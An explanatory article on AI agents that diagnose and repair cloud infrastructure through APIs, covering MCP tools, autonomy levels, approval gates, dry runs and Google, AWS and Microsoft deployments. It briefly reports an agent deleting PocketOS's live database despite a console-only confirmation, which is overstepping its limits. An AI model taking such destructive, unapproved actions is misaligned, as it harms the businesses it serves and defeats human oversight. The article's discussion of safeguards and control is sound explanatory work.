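# AI agents that manage infrastructure and security through APIs

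## What does it mean for an AI agent to manage infrastructure?

Infrastructure means the machines and supporting software that an application needs to run. An online shop, for example, needs servers, the computers that run its programs, and databases to hold its orders and customer accounts. Networks carry traffic between those machines and to shoppers, and access rules determine which people and programs may use which parts. Whether a company owns all of this or rents it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), the infrastructure needs constant attention because disks fill, machines fail, traffic rises and attackers look for openings. Engineers have long done that work with the help of programs they wrote, and companies now give some of it to AI agents.

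Here, an agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The model itself produces only text. It can write a request for a server's error log, but other software has to send the request and return the result. That software, called the harness, gives the model context and tools, runs its tool calls, and determines when it must stop or ask a person. Most of the tools call an API (application programming interface), which lets one program get data from another or have it take an action. Engineers' scripts use the same APIs.

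### Looking at a system and changing it

A system's control plane is the part that configures and directs the rest. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term to networking, where a router's control plane creates and distributes the rules that its data plane follows when moving packets of data. In a cloud service, the data plane does what the customer is paying for, such as running a server or returning a stored file. An engineer who wants a new server sends one request to the control plane, which then finds a physical machine with room, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds the rules about which traffic may reach the server.

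Requests to a control plane can create, read, update, delete or list resources. Only creating, updating and deleting change the system. An agent that misreads a log may waste an hour of an engineer's time, but deleting the wrong server affects customers. Both kinds of request go to the same control plane, so it is mainly the agent's permissions that determine whether it can make changes or only read. AWS's Cloud Control API, for example, provides a single way to create or delete resources across many services but cannot access the data stored inside them, so a program could have permission to delete a whole database without permission to read the orders in it.

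A configuration change alters a setting that governs how a system behaves. Before a sale, the shop's engineers might raise the number of copies of the checkout program from two to three. Remediation is a change to a running system that ends a fault or closes a security weakness. If a new release of the checkout program rejects valid cards, restoring the previous release is a remediation. A remediation is itself a change, and Google's *Introduction* to how it runs its services attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. Google bases the figure on its own experience and gives no counts, but if it is roughly right, an agent with permission to make repairs also has permission to take the kind of action that most often causes outages.

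An AI agent can change only the systems it can access. Some platforms offer certain operations only through a web console, while an API-first platform makes everything an operator can do available through a documented API as well. Crossplane, an open-source project that makes software for building API-first platforms, argues that agents need them. It says that in most organisations, files in a code repository record how the system should look, the cloud providers hold its actual state, and the rules about changes are scattered across settings and the memories of staff. A person can ask a colleague for missing information, but an agent gets stuck. Crossplane would put all of this information behind one interface. An agent could then find that a service should have three copies, that two are healthy and one is still starting, and that changes to live systems need approval during office hours.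 It would submit a new target state, and other software would make the changes. Crossplane is promoting its own product, and its argument doesn't address the hardest part of the job, which is choosing the right target. Software behind a uniform API will carry out a mistaken target as readily as a sound one unless a rule forbids it.

### Keeping services running and keeping attackers out

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping services available and fast. It began in 2003 with a team of seven engineers at Google, which describes it as what happens when a software engineer designs an operations team. SRE engineers monitor their services, plan capacity, manage changes and respond to emergencies. SRE has aimed to automate this work from the start, and its engineers are supposed to spend no more than half their time on it and the rest writing software that makes it unnecessary.

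Emergencies arrive as alerts, which in Google's usage mean that a person must act immediately, whereas a ticket can wait a few days. Google wants an on-call engineer to face at most two such events in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, because more than that leaves no time to investigate properly. It also wants the engineer to have a playbook of troubleshooting steps written in advance, and reports that using one improves repair time roughly threefold compared with improvising. Both rules reflect how limited an engineer's attention is, which partly explains the appeal of an agent that can start investigating as soon as an alert fires.

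Security operations is the work of detecting attacks and containing them. Many organisations give it to a security operations centre. *To SOC or not to SOC* (David S, 2023), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how such a centre usually works. Software collects logs from many sources, compares them with one another and with a set of rules, and raises alerts, which analysts then sort through. Much of the skill is in the sorting. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes an event from an incident. An event is anything observable, such as a login. An incident, such as a thief logging in with a stolen password, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or breaks the law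 or a security policy. Once the analysts have found an incident, they have to contain it, remove whatever the attacker left behind and restore the affected systems. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The security centre is often separate from the team that runs the service, so that the people who can change a system are not the only ones checking its logs for misuse. David S thinks that services built entirely from a cloud provider's ready-made parts, and designed to be secure from the start, can often manage without a full centre, with the operations team doing its own monitoring, so the two jobs already overlapped before agents were introduced. The jobs look much alike for an agent, since both begin with an alert, move on to diagnosis and may end in a change. Sometimes even the change is the same, as cutting a server off from the network can take the same API call whether the server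 is faulty or infected. The main difference is that an attacker, unlike a fault such as a full disk, may try to mislead whoever is investigating.

### From scripts to language models

People wanted to automate this work long before language models existed. In a chapter on the history of its own automation, Google describes five stages, using the example of database failover, which means switching to a standby copy when the main database goes down. At first an engineer does this by hand. Then someone writes a script and keeps it among their own files. Next, the team builds the script into a shared, general tool. Later, the database ships with its own failover script. Finally, the database detects the fault and switches over without help. On Google's advertising databases, a manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes, while a program that engineers finished in 2009 did it in under 30 seconds in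 95% of cases.

Google's early automation scripts logged in to each machine, so people needed full administrator rights on many of them. Security staff disliked this, and engineers replaced the logins with small servers that accept specific requests from authorised callers and record who sent each request and the result. Google also wrote its own software in place of cheaper products that had no API. Google therefore already had much of what an agent needs from a platform, built for ordinary automation.

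Fixed automation does exactly what its writer specified, which can be disastrous in a situation the writer did not foresee. Google's engineers once set up a very large storage cluster so that each machine left its first disk unused. A year later, another piece of automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage configured and was safe to wipe, and it wiped the entire cluster. Google had other live copies of the data.

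In 2001, IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. It called for "autonomic" systems that would manage themselves, by analogy with the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious thought. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out a design in which each component has a manager program that repeatedly monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, drawing throughout on a shared store of knowledge. In the paper's example, an accounting system is upgraded with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong figures coming out of three of them, and the system returns to its old version. A diagnostic program then searches the logs and a record of module dependencies to identify the module at fault, and sends a report to a developer.

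Part of that vision is now routine. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running packaged programs (containers) across many machines. An operator declares a desired state, such as three running copies of the checkout program. A controller keeps comparing that with the current state and, when the two differ, sends the control plane requests that bring them closer. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to how a thermostat works. Software that works this way across a cluster is called an orchestrator. Kubernetes describes its own as self-healing, meaning that it restarts containers that fail, replaces lost copies and stops sending traffic to unhealthy ones. But it cannot repair the program inside a container, so if a bug makes the checkout program crash on startup, the program will crash again when Kubernetes restarts it.

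At that point, a language-model agent can read the error message, look through the week's changes, find that the new release expects a setting nobody supplied, and propose adding the setting or going back to the old release. Nobody had to write a rule for that combination of facts beforehand. Diagrid's *The Evolution of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a Kubernetes controller by a single step, the choice of the next action. A controller follows logic that a developer wrote, so it cannot choose a novel action, whereas in an agent a language model chooses. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own practice, argues that Google's services have grown too complex for deterministic automation to handle fully, and that language models can use material that older tools could not process in time, such as users' complaints on forums.

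A language model makes infrastructure management less predictable. An engineer can read a controller's code, test it, and expect the same response to the same conditions. A language model may respond differently to the same alert on two occasions, or to two alerts that differ only in wording, and engineers can't trace the choice to a line of code. Predictable software can also fail badly, as the wiped storage cluster shows, but Google's engineers could find the false assumption behind that failure and remove it. As Google puts it, a bug fixed in the code is fixed "once and forever". Engineers can't correct a language model's judgement this directly, but they can add an instruction or a check to the harness and then test whether the mistake has become rarer.

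In practice, the old layers stay in place beneath the agent. If the agent decides the shop needs a third copy of its checkout program, it will usually change the declared number of copies and let the Kubernetes controller create the new one.

### How much the agent does alone

"Managing" can mean anything from suggesting the cause of a problem to repairing a live service overnight without supervision. Kephart and Chess expected software to first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and later, as people came to trust it, make and carry out lower-level decisions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide the same progression into five levels of autonomy, L0 to L4.

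| Level | Investigates | Approves | Executes | Directs a repair of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, high | Agent | Agent, for defined cases | Agent, for defined cases | Person |
| L4, full | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Google's own version of the table labels the approval column "Mitigate", though the text below it makes clear that the column records who approves. The table also includes monitoring, which is automated at every level, even L0. The text describes L0 as wholly human, but the alerts that people investigate at that level presumably come from automated monitoring.

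An L1 agent cannot make changes. An L2 agent can, but a person must approve each plan. An L3 agent acts without that approval, and the person may hear about the change only afterwards. Levels describe kinds of action more than products, so one agent can work at several levels. Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts on live services, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The level also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. An L3 agent that may only restart one server has a smaller blast radius (the number of systems, users or records that one wrong action can affect) than an L2 agent that proposes new routes for a whole network, if the person approving them is tired or in a hurry.

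The scheme also limits the agent's autonomy in unfamiliar cases. At L3 the agent acts without approval only in well-defined scenarios, and people still handle novel situations that need several steps. The agent therefore uses the abilities that distinguish a language model from a script mostly to investigate, and the changes it makes without approval are ones an engineer could describe in advance. The agent works out untried sequences of actions only at L4, where it also watches the effects and reverses course or tries something else if the first attempt fails.

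## How does an agent turn an alert into a change through an API?

Suppose that at 14:05 the online shop's monitoring system raises an alert because 22% of checkouts have failed in the past three minutes. An agent handles the alert in a loop. The harness sends the model the alert and some background, and the model replies by requesting a tool call. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text it sends the model. The model then reads everything collected so far and either requests another call or finishes. The loop ends when the agent has changed something and confirmed that the fault has gone, left a proposed change for a person to approve, or handed the unsolved problem to a person, which engineers call escalation.

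### From the alert to a diagnosis

An alert contains little more than the name of a service, a measurement and the threshold it crossed. Before the model runs, the harness adds the playbook for checkout failures, a list of recent changes, descriptions of the available tools, and instructions about which actions need approval. All this text is the model's context. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole context each time, with the latest result at the end. The context has to fit within a maximum length, called the context window. The raw log of a busy service could fill it immediately, so a well-built tool returns a summary, such as a count of identical errors.

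In this case the model first asks for the checkout program's errors. In simplified form, the request and its result look like this (GET marks a request that only reads):

```
GET /services/checkout/errors?since=14:00

401 errors, all with the same message:
"orders-db refused the connection: limit of 20 reached"
```

A database accepts a limited number of connections at a time, and each checkout needs one to record the order. From the message, the model can tell why checkouts are failing but not why the limit has become a problem today. There may be more shoppers than usual, a fault in the checkout program may be leaving old connections open, or somebody may have lowered the limit. A rush of shoppers would raise the number of checkouts, and unclosed connections would build up gradually, so the model requests the number of checkouts and open connections over time.

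```
GET /metrics?names=checkouts,orders-db.connections&from=13:30&to=14:05

              checkouts per minute   open connections
13:30-14:01   590 to 620             41 to 46
14:02-14:05   600 to 615             20
```

The number of checkouts is steady, and connections fell to exactly 20 within a minute. Neither a rush nor a slow leak would cause that, so the remaining explanation is the connection limit itself.

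```
GET /databases/orders-db/settings/max_connections

value: 20   revision: 7
changed at 14:02 from 100 to 20 by the deployment pipeline
note: "Shrink the test database to save money"
```

An edit meant for a test database probably reached the live one. That would explain the timing, the limit of 20 and the error message, but it doesn't yet mean the agent should restore the limit to 100. The same edit might have moved the live database to a smaller machine, where 100 connections would exhaust the memory. So far the agent's requests have only read data.

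### How the model gets its tools

The model could request the list of errors only because the harness had described a tool for it. Many harnesses get such descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. For example, the maker of a monitoring system can write one MCP server, a program that presents the system's functions as tools, and any harness with an MCP client can use it. Without a shared standard, each harness would need its own code to connect to each system.

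Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this, defines two main requests. The client first sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool accepts. The harness puts these in the model's context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call`, which for the first query above might contain:

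```
name: get_errors
arguments: { service: "checkout", since: "14:00" }
```

The server checks the arguments, sends the request to the monitoring system's API and returns the result. The model writes only the tool's name and the arguments, and other software adds the token, a secret string that proves to the API who is calling and what the caller may do. A server can also list fewer tools for callers with fewer permissions, so that a read-only agent never receives a tool for deleting.

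Tools can be labelled, for example as read-only or destructive, and harnesses use the labels to decide when to ask a person for approval. According to Anthropic's rules for its directory of MCP servers, its assistant Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without confirmation but always prompts the user before running one labelled destructive. But the label comes from whoever wrote the server, who could mark a delete tool as read-only by mistake or on purpose. The MCP specification therefore tells clients to trust labels only from servers they already trust. It also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An L3 agent, which acts without approval in defined cases, doesn't follow that recommendation.

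Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the protocol's current version in July 2026, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many agents are at work. In the same announcement, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. This is a more direct measure of agent activity, but it counts queries rather than changes.

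The July version also requires each request sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, a label that network equipment can read without opening the message. A company could therefore block every call to a tool named `delete_database` at a single point in its network. This works only if the server has a separate tool for deleting databases, which servers for large APIs often lack.

### When an API has too many operations

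An API's endpoints are the addresses at which it accepts requests, such as one for listing databases and another for changing a database's settings. The obvious design for an MCP server, with one tool per endpoint, becomes impractical when there are hundreds of endpoints, as freeCodeCamp explains in a tutorial on agents for cloud infrastructure. The model has to read every tool's description before choosing one, and developers have to maintain all the tools and add another for each new endpoint.

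Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, has measured the first of these problems. Models read text in fragments of a few characters, called tokens, which are unrelated to the secret tokens that identify callers. In *Code Mode*, the company's account of its MCP server, Carey calculates that one tool for each of its more than 2,500 endpoints would take up 1.17 million text tokens, more than the context window of the most advanced models at the time. That is a little under 470 per endpoint. At the same rate, the 143 endpoints that Glama's *Sevalla MCP server* counts for Sevalla, a smaller hosting provider, would need about 67,000. A current model can hold that many, but the harness would have to include them at every step of the loop, which is wasteful, and the model might pick the wrong tool from among 143.

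Cloudflare's server has just two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens however large the API grows. The model writes a short program for each tool to run. A `search` program runs over the API's specification, the document that defines every endpoint, and returns only the matching entries to the model. An `execute` program sends requests to the API. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from floods of hostile traffic. The model's first program finds ten operations that concern firewall rules. The second looks up the names of the rule categories, the third lists the site's existing rules, and the fourth fetches the current settings of the two that matter. One program can send many requests and discard most of what they return, so a check of 100 servers might add only the three faulty ones to the model's context. The example ends before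 the agent changes anything, so it shows only the easier part of the job.

The server runs these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no file system or stored secrets and can't contact other sites unless the operator allows it. Cloudflare's documentation explains that the program receives a function for sending API requests, while the token stays outside with the software that runs the sandbox. This protects the host machine and the token, but not the customer's infrastructure, because the function will send any request the token permits, including one to delete a database. freeCodeCamp's tutorial overstates this protection when it credits the sandbox with making infrastructure operations safe. To protect their infrastructure, users must rely on the permissions they choose when connecting the agent.

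Search-and-execute also makes it harder to tell whether an action reads or changes something. Every action reaches a harness or a network filter as a call to `execute`, so the filter on `delete_database` would catch nothing. Only the program inside the call shows whether it lists databases or deletes them. Anthropic's directory rejects any tool that accepts both read and write requests, and prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

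Sevalla first copied Cloudflare's two-tool design, crediting Cloudflare, but has since replaced it with 27 tools. Twenty-two do everyday jobs such as reading logs or deploying a release, and five general tools cover the rest of the API. To use a general tool, the model supplies the identifier of an operation from a reviewed list, and the server picks the address and the type of request, so the general tool for reading cannot delete anything. Sevalla's automated tests now check the tools against Anthropic's directory rules, and those rules are probably part of the reason for the redesign.

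Stainless, which generates MCP servers for other companies, announced in January that it had dropped every design except a documentation search and a code tool (Clark, 2026, *MCP servers now support Code Mode only*). WordPress VIP, a hosting service, instead provides dedicated tools and lets the agent write its own request only when none of them fits. For repairing live systems, dedicated tools look like the better default, since the harness can require approval for a deletion without requiring it for every query. They lose this advantage over search-and-execute when the agent's token is read-only.

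### How much the harness should supply

A harness can give the model background information and a simulator as well as tools. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether including everything helps. The study used the same model (GPT-5.4) with five levels of harness. The first level provided only the task. The second added manuals, the third measurements and logs, the fourth the system's layout and governing equations, and the fifth a simulator for trying out actions.

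The tasks came from two simulated systems, the liquid cooling of a ten-rack data hall and a power grid with 14 substations. Each system had 120 tasks of 12 kinds, ranging from reporting a current reading to choosing an intervention that would affect a future reading. Lin and colleagues used half the tasks to find, for each kind, the lowest level at which the agent did about as well as at its best level. They then tested those choices on the other half.

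| What the harness supplied | Cooling: score | Cooling: text used | Grid: score | Grid: text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.652 | 1.00 | 0.806 | 1.00 |
| A level picked by a language model | 0.626 | 0.93 | 0.744 | 1.03 |
| The level found sufficient in the first half | 0.670 | 0.86 | 0.762 | 0.88 |
| That level, then everything if the agent's self-check failed | 0.715 | 1.15 | 0.782 | 1.03 |

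Scores run from 0 to 1, and the amount of text is relative to supplying everything. On the cooling tasks, supplying less raised the score by 0.018, no more than the variation between runs, so the 14% reduction in text is better established than the gain in accuracy. The higher score in the last row is probably due in large part to the second attempt. The agent scored 0.711 when Lin and colleagues gave it everything and had it reflect on its failures and retry, a method called Reflexion, though it used almost twice as much text. On the grid, supplying everything gave the highest score of the four.

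Extra material sometimes helps and sometimes only costs money, and the experiment gives no general rule for telling which. Asking a language model to choose the level lowered the score on both systems, so a team that wants to trim its agent's context would do better to test different amounts on its own past incidents. The experiment also differs from the shop's checkout because it used 60 test tasks on each of two simulated physical systems, with none of the faulty sensors or human approvals of real operations. In the approach in the table's last row, an agent that fails its own check receives all the tools and permissions at once, which fits badly with least privilege, the security rule that an identity holds only the permissions its present task needs.

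### Three ways to write the repair

The most direct way for the shop's agent to raise the limit is to send the database service a request that sets it to 100, which takes effect within seconds. A reviewer would see only the request beforehand and an entry in the provider's log of API calls afterwards. To undo the change, someone has to send the old value, so the agent needs to record it before making the change. A deletion may leave no old value to restore. Sevalla warns that an agent with a company administrator's key can permanently delete applications, databases and their backups.

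The limit of 20 came from the deployment pipeline, a series of automated steps that applies settings from text files in a code repository. Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code. If the agent uses the direct request to change only the live database, the file will still contain 20, and the next pipeline run may bring the fault back.

The agent could instead edit the file and submit the edit for review. The reviewer then sees the old line next to the new one, the agent's explanation, and usually a plan from the pipeline listing what it would create, alter or delete. The plan deserves more attention than the edit, because some settings can't be changed in place, and a one-line edit to one of them can make the pipeline delete a database and create an empty one. The pipeline changes the live system, so the agent doesn't need permission to do so. Undoing the edit means restoring the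 previous version of the file and running the pipeline again, which brings back settings but not lost data. The main drawback is that checkouts keep failing while the edit waits for a reviewer and the pipeline runs.

With a declared target state, the agent changes the value that a controller enforces, for example by raising the declared number of checkout copies in Kubernetes. A pipeline typically acts when someone starts it, whereas a controller keeps comparing the live state with the declared one and correcting any differences. The controller therefore maintains the agent's change even if it is a mistake. An engineer who corrects the live setting by hand may see the controller put the mistake back, and has to change the declaration instead. To undo a change, the agent or an engineer declares the earlier state, and the controller works out the steps. A declaration kept in a repository gets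 the same line-by-line review as infrastructure code, but if the agent sends it straight to the control plane, it is no easier to review than a direct request.

While checkouts are failing, the shop would reasonably use two of these, a direct request to end the fault and an edit to the file to make the repair last. Until a reviewer accepts the edit, the live setting and the file will differ, so nobody should run the pipeline, which could restore the old setting.

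### From dry run to recheck

A web console helps people avoid mistakes. A menu shows the permitted values, a banner warns that a setting will restart the database, and users must type the database's name before deleting it. An agent calling the API gets none of this help unless the API also provides it. An API that was adequate for scripts, whose authors had read the documentation and tested the calls beforehand, may therefore be dangerous when a model composes a request for the first time.

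Like a menu, the API's schema helps limit what an agent can submit. If the schema defines `max_connections` as a whole number between 5 and 500, the API can reject the text "one hundred" or the number 10,000. The API should also reject a misspelled setting. If it ignores the setting and reports success, the agent will continue as though it had made the change.

A dry run, a request that reports what a change would do without making it, can take the place of the banner. The agent sends its proposed change (PATCH marks a request that alters something) with the dry-run option on:

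```
PATCH /databases/orders-db/settings?dry_run=true
{ max_connections: 100, only_if_revision: 7 }

would change: max_connections from 20 to 100
restart needed: no
memory in use with 100 connections: 61%
```

The result shows that the machine has enough memory for 100 connections, which was still in doubt after the diagnosis. But dry runs vary a lot in how much they check. Some only confirm that the request is well formed and the caller has permission, and an agent that treats such a result as a forecast of the change's effects will be overconfident.

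A confirmation box that exists only in the console doesn't protect against API requests, as the software company PocketOS found when an agent deleted its live database. The July version of MCP lets servers ask for confirmation themselves. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input. The harness then asks the user and resends the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database provider, wants to use this to have users confirm a query that would delete data or the cost of a new project.

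Sending a call again can repeat a change that has already been made. If the database service raises the limit but the connection drops before its reply arrives, the harness can't tell whether the change happened. Repeating this request is harmless, because setting the limit to 100 twice has the same result as setting it once. Engineers call such an operation idempotent. Creating a server is not idempotent, so a repeated request could leave the shop paying for two. APIs can prevent this with idempotency keys. The caller attaches a unique string to each intended action, and if the same string arrives again, the API returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The harness should generate the key and reuse it, since a model told to try again may write a slightly different request with a new key. This protection has to come from the API or the server behind the tool, because idempotency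 "is not directly enforced by MCP", according to the US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, as quoted by the AI company TinyFish.

At L2, the agent shows the dry run to an engineer for approval. In some designs, the request then goes through a safety gateway, a separate service that checks the change and is the only component allowed to execute it.

```
PATCH /databases/orders-db/settings
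Idempotency-Key: alert-1405-raise-limit
{ max_connections: 100, only_if_revision: 7 }

applied at 14:11   revision: 8
```

The condition `only_if_revision: 7` makes the API refuse the request if anyone has changed the settings since the agent read them. This matters because an engineer may well be working on the same alert.

If the API rejects a call, the agent's next step depends on the error message. MCP distinguishes errors in the structure of a call, such as a tool that doesn't exist, from errors in carrying it out, such as a value out of range. It recommends passing execution errors to the model, which can often correct its arguments and try again. The model needs a specific message to do this, and Anthropic's directory rejects servers that return only "Bad Request". Sevalla's API names the missing permission when it rejects a call. If the agent's token lacks permission, however, the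 agent should stop instead of retrying and ask a person, who may have withheld the permission on purpose.

The reply "applied" confirms that the setting changed but not that shoppers can pay. The harness waits a few minutes and repeats the measurements that revealed the fault:

```
GET /metrics?names=checkouts.failed,orders-db.connections&from=14:12&to=14:17

failed checkouts: 0.1%   open connections: 42 to 45
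```

Both are back to normal, and the agent submits its edit to the file so that the pipeline won't restore the limit of 20. If checkouts had kept failing, the diagnosis would have been wrong or incomplete, and the agent should have reversed its change before trying anything else. After several partly successful repairs, it soon becomes impossible to tell which one did what. A harness also needs a limit on how long the agent keeps trying. Lin and colleagues stopped their agent after 20 rounds of tool use or five minutes. An agent that reaches its limit during a real incident should escalate to an engineer and pass on its queries, their results and the explanations it has ruled out, so that the engineer doesn't have to start again from the alert.

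## Where do agents already change live services, and with what results?

Google runs agents on its own services, while AWS and Microsoft sell agents that work on their customers' systems. All three companies let an agent start investigating without human approval when an alert fires, but they differ in what the agent may do once it has chosen a repair. The table shows the arrangements each company had described by autumn 2026.

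| Agent | Can it change live systems? | When does it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Alert | No | Never |
| Google's AI Operator | Yes | For minor incidents |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Only if the customer turns this on | Never |
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | Yes, within the permissions it has | When its plan or task is set to Autonomous |

### Google's AI Operator

AI Alert intercepts an alert before it reaches an engineer. It has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and service dependency records. It then attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the supporting data, and either an engineer or AI Operator takes over.

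AI Operator is the agent that can make changes. It runs several investigations in parallel, using examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, whereas the online shop's agent ruled out explanations for the failed checkouts one at a time. In complicated cases, it can start more agents to examine parts of the problem. Engineers can follow its reasoning on a shared screen and comment or redirect it at any step.

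When AI Operator has settled on a cause, it selects a mitigation, Google's term for a change that stops the harm to users, whether or not it fixes the underlying fault. For example, a mitigation might move traffic away from a failing group of machines. An engineer must approve mitigations for critical operations. For minor incidents, the agent proceeds without approval unless Google's safety gateway rates the current risk as too high and refers the decision to an engineer. After applying the mitigation, the agent waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and devises another mitigation. If it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it escalates to an engineer and posts its whole investigation to the incident's page.

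Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define a minor incident, but they say the aim is for agents to handle routine, predictable problems, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known type of temporary failure, and leave new and complicated ones to engineers. In a companion post, two of them, Malesevic and Heiser, write that agents mitigate incidents autonomously "in some cases", and that Google sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works. That leaves agents with faults that are too varied for a script but familiar enough for Google to trust a model with them. Google hasn't published what share of its incidents these are.

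Papapanagiotou and colleagues' main figure for AI Operator is that it has "successfully run across thousands of incidents". This might include runs in which the agent investigated for ten minutes and then escalated, so we can't infer thousands of successful repairs from it. They don't report how often the agent changed something, how often it did so without approval, or how often its changes helped or did damage. They describe one incident that it handled correctly and one in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to mitigate the problem.

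Google almost certainly has better numbers. Every night it tests its agents on recent real incidents and compares their answers with the mitigations that engineers confirmed as correct. An agent that answers "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the right program and version. Google lets an agent act alone on a type of incident only after a sustained, statistically significant success rate on these tests, but it publishes neither the rates nor the threshold. The reference answers may also contain some errors. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which mitigation ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. An engineer who has just finished a long incident might well accept a suggestion that is only roughly right.

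### What Google's gains measure

Google's best-documented gain comes from Incident Hypothesis, a tool that makes no changes. During an incident, it gives the engineer a single likely cause and some steps for checking it. In an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the hypothesis, the tool reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10%. If incidents were assigned at random, the two groups should have been similarly difficult, so the difference is probably due to the tool. Google doesn't give the number of incidents, the original average or a margin of error, but this is still the strongest evidence in the paper because it has a comparison group.

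Google reports a larger reduction, roughly 44%, for Investigation Dashboards. These show the relevant measurements, playbook entries and similar past incidents on one screen, and run more than a hundred automatic checks written by Google's product teams. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents". Teams presumably write checks for faults they have seen before, so the gain across all incidents would be smaller. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't mention an A/B test for this figure or explain what they compared. The dashboards also let an engineer start a repair directly from the playbook, which may account for part of the time saved. Google also reports that automatic anomaly detection raised the number of findings by 195%, but these are anomalies the software flagged, and some may have been unrelated to the incident.

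With both tools, an engineer still decides what to change, so the 10% and the 44% are not evidence that AI Operator repairs services well. Google credits Detectr, which reads users' complaints to spot outages that ordinary monitoring misses, with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. That gain comes from noticing problems earlier, so it isn't evidence of AI Operator's skill at repairs either.

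### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS's agent at first only investigated problems. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. AWS's *Document history* dates its general release to March 30, 2026, and a page on letting it make changes appeared on August 25. For almost five months after release, customers had to carry out the agent's suggested repairs by other means.

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a typical investigation. An alarm goes off because a network firewall is blocking legitimate traffic, and a small program forwards it to the agent. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network's routes and the record of recent API calls, looks for the change that caused the blockage, and writes a plan for an engineer to review. AWS demonstrated this with three faults, including a list that blocked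 a needed website and replies that took a different route from the requests. AWS sells the agent and prepared these examples, so they illustrate what the agent does but are weaker evidence of its reliability.

AWS calls the ability it added in August "directed actions" because an operator has to ask for each one. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent can perform read-only actions by default, but the customer must enable actions that create or modify resources. AWS's log of API calls links each action to the person who approved it.

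Three days later, Takayama (2026) published *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a test of the feature on two of AWS's sample faults. In the first, Takayama deleted the rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included adding an access rule, but the agent could not do this because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported operations. The second fault was a broken network connection. The agent asked for permission to add a route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

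Two staged faults are too few to estimate how often the agent is right, but they show that the approval step works and that AWS had set narrow limits, since the list left out even an ordinary firewall repair. According to AWS's guide, which Takayama also quotes, the agent refuses to delete resources even if the customer's permissions allow it and an operator approves.

The results AWS claims are much bigger than Google's. In Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian credits the agent with "3–5x faster incident resolution". In its documentation, AWS promises resolution in minutes instead of hours. AWS explains neither figure. Sivasubramanian made his claim in March, when the agent could not yet make changes and people still did the repairs, so any real gain must have come from faster investigation.

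Since June, customers have been able to rate the accuracy of each investigation the agent completes on their systems and view the combined results, according to AWS's changelog. A company could use those ratings to see which kinds of incident the agent diagnoses accurately before letting it propose changes for them.

In December, AWS introduced Ops Agent as a successor to DevOps Agent, whose defaults are described above. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Ops Agent can review changes before they go live and help investigate and resolve incidents. DevOps Agent can now also exchange logs, measurements and records of permission changes during an incident with an agent from New Relic, which sells monitoring software. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution*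 describes this integration as a public preview, and it covers only investigation.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud has more freedom. In July 2025, Microsoft told customers that the agent would need their approval for any action it took on their behalf. By October 2026, the agent had two main modes, described in Microsoft's *Run Modes*. In Review mode, it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

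The defaults are confusing. A new agent starts in Review mode, but customers set the mode separately for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and the listed default for both is Autonomous. Microsoft also describes the agent's overall mode as the fallback for plans and tasks without their own mode. Most likely, the form for creating a plan has Autonomous already selected. If so, a customer could create an agent in Review mode, add a plan for live incidents without changing the plan's mode, and end up with an agent that repairs live services without asking first. The default for response plans also conflicts with Microsoft's recommendation to use Review for production incidents and security alerts.

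In Review mode, the approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds separate rules for those tools.

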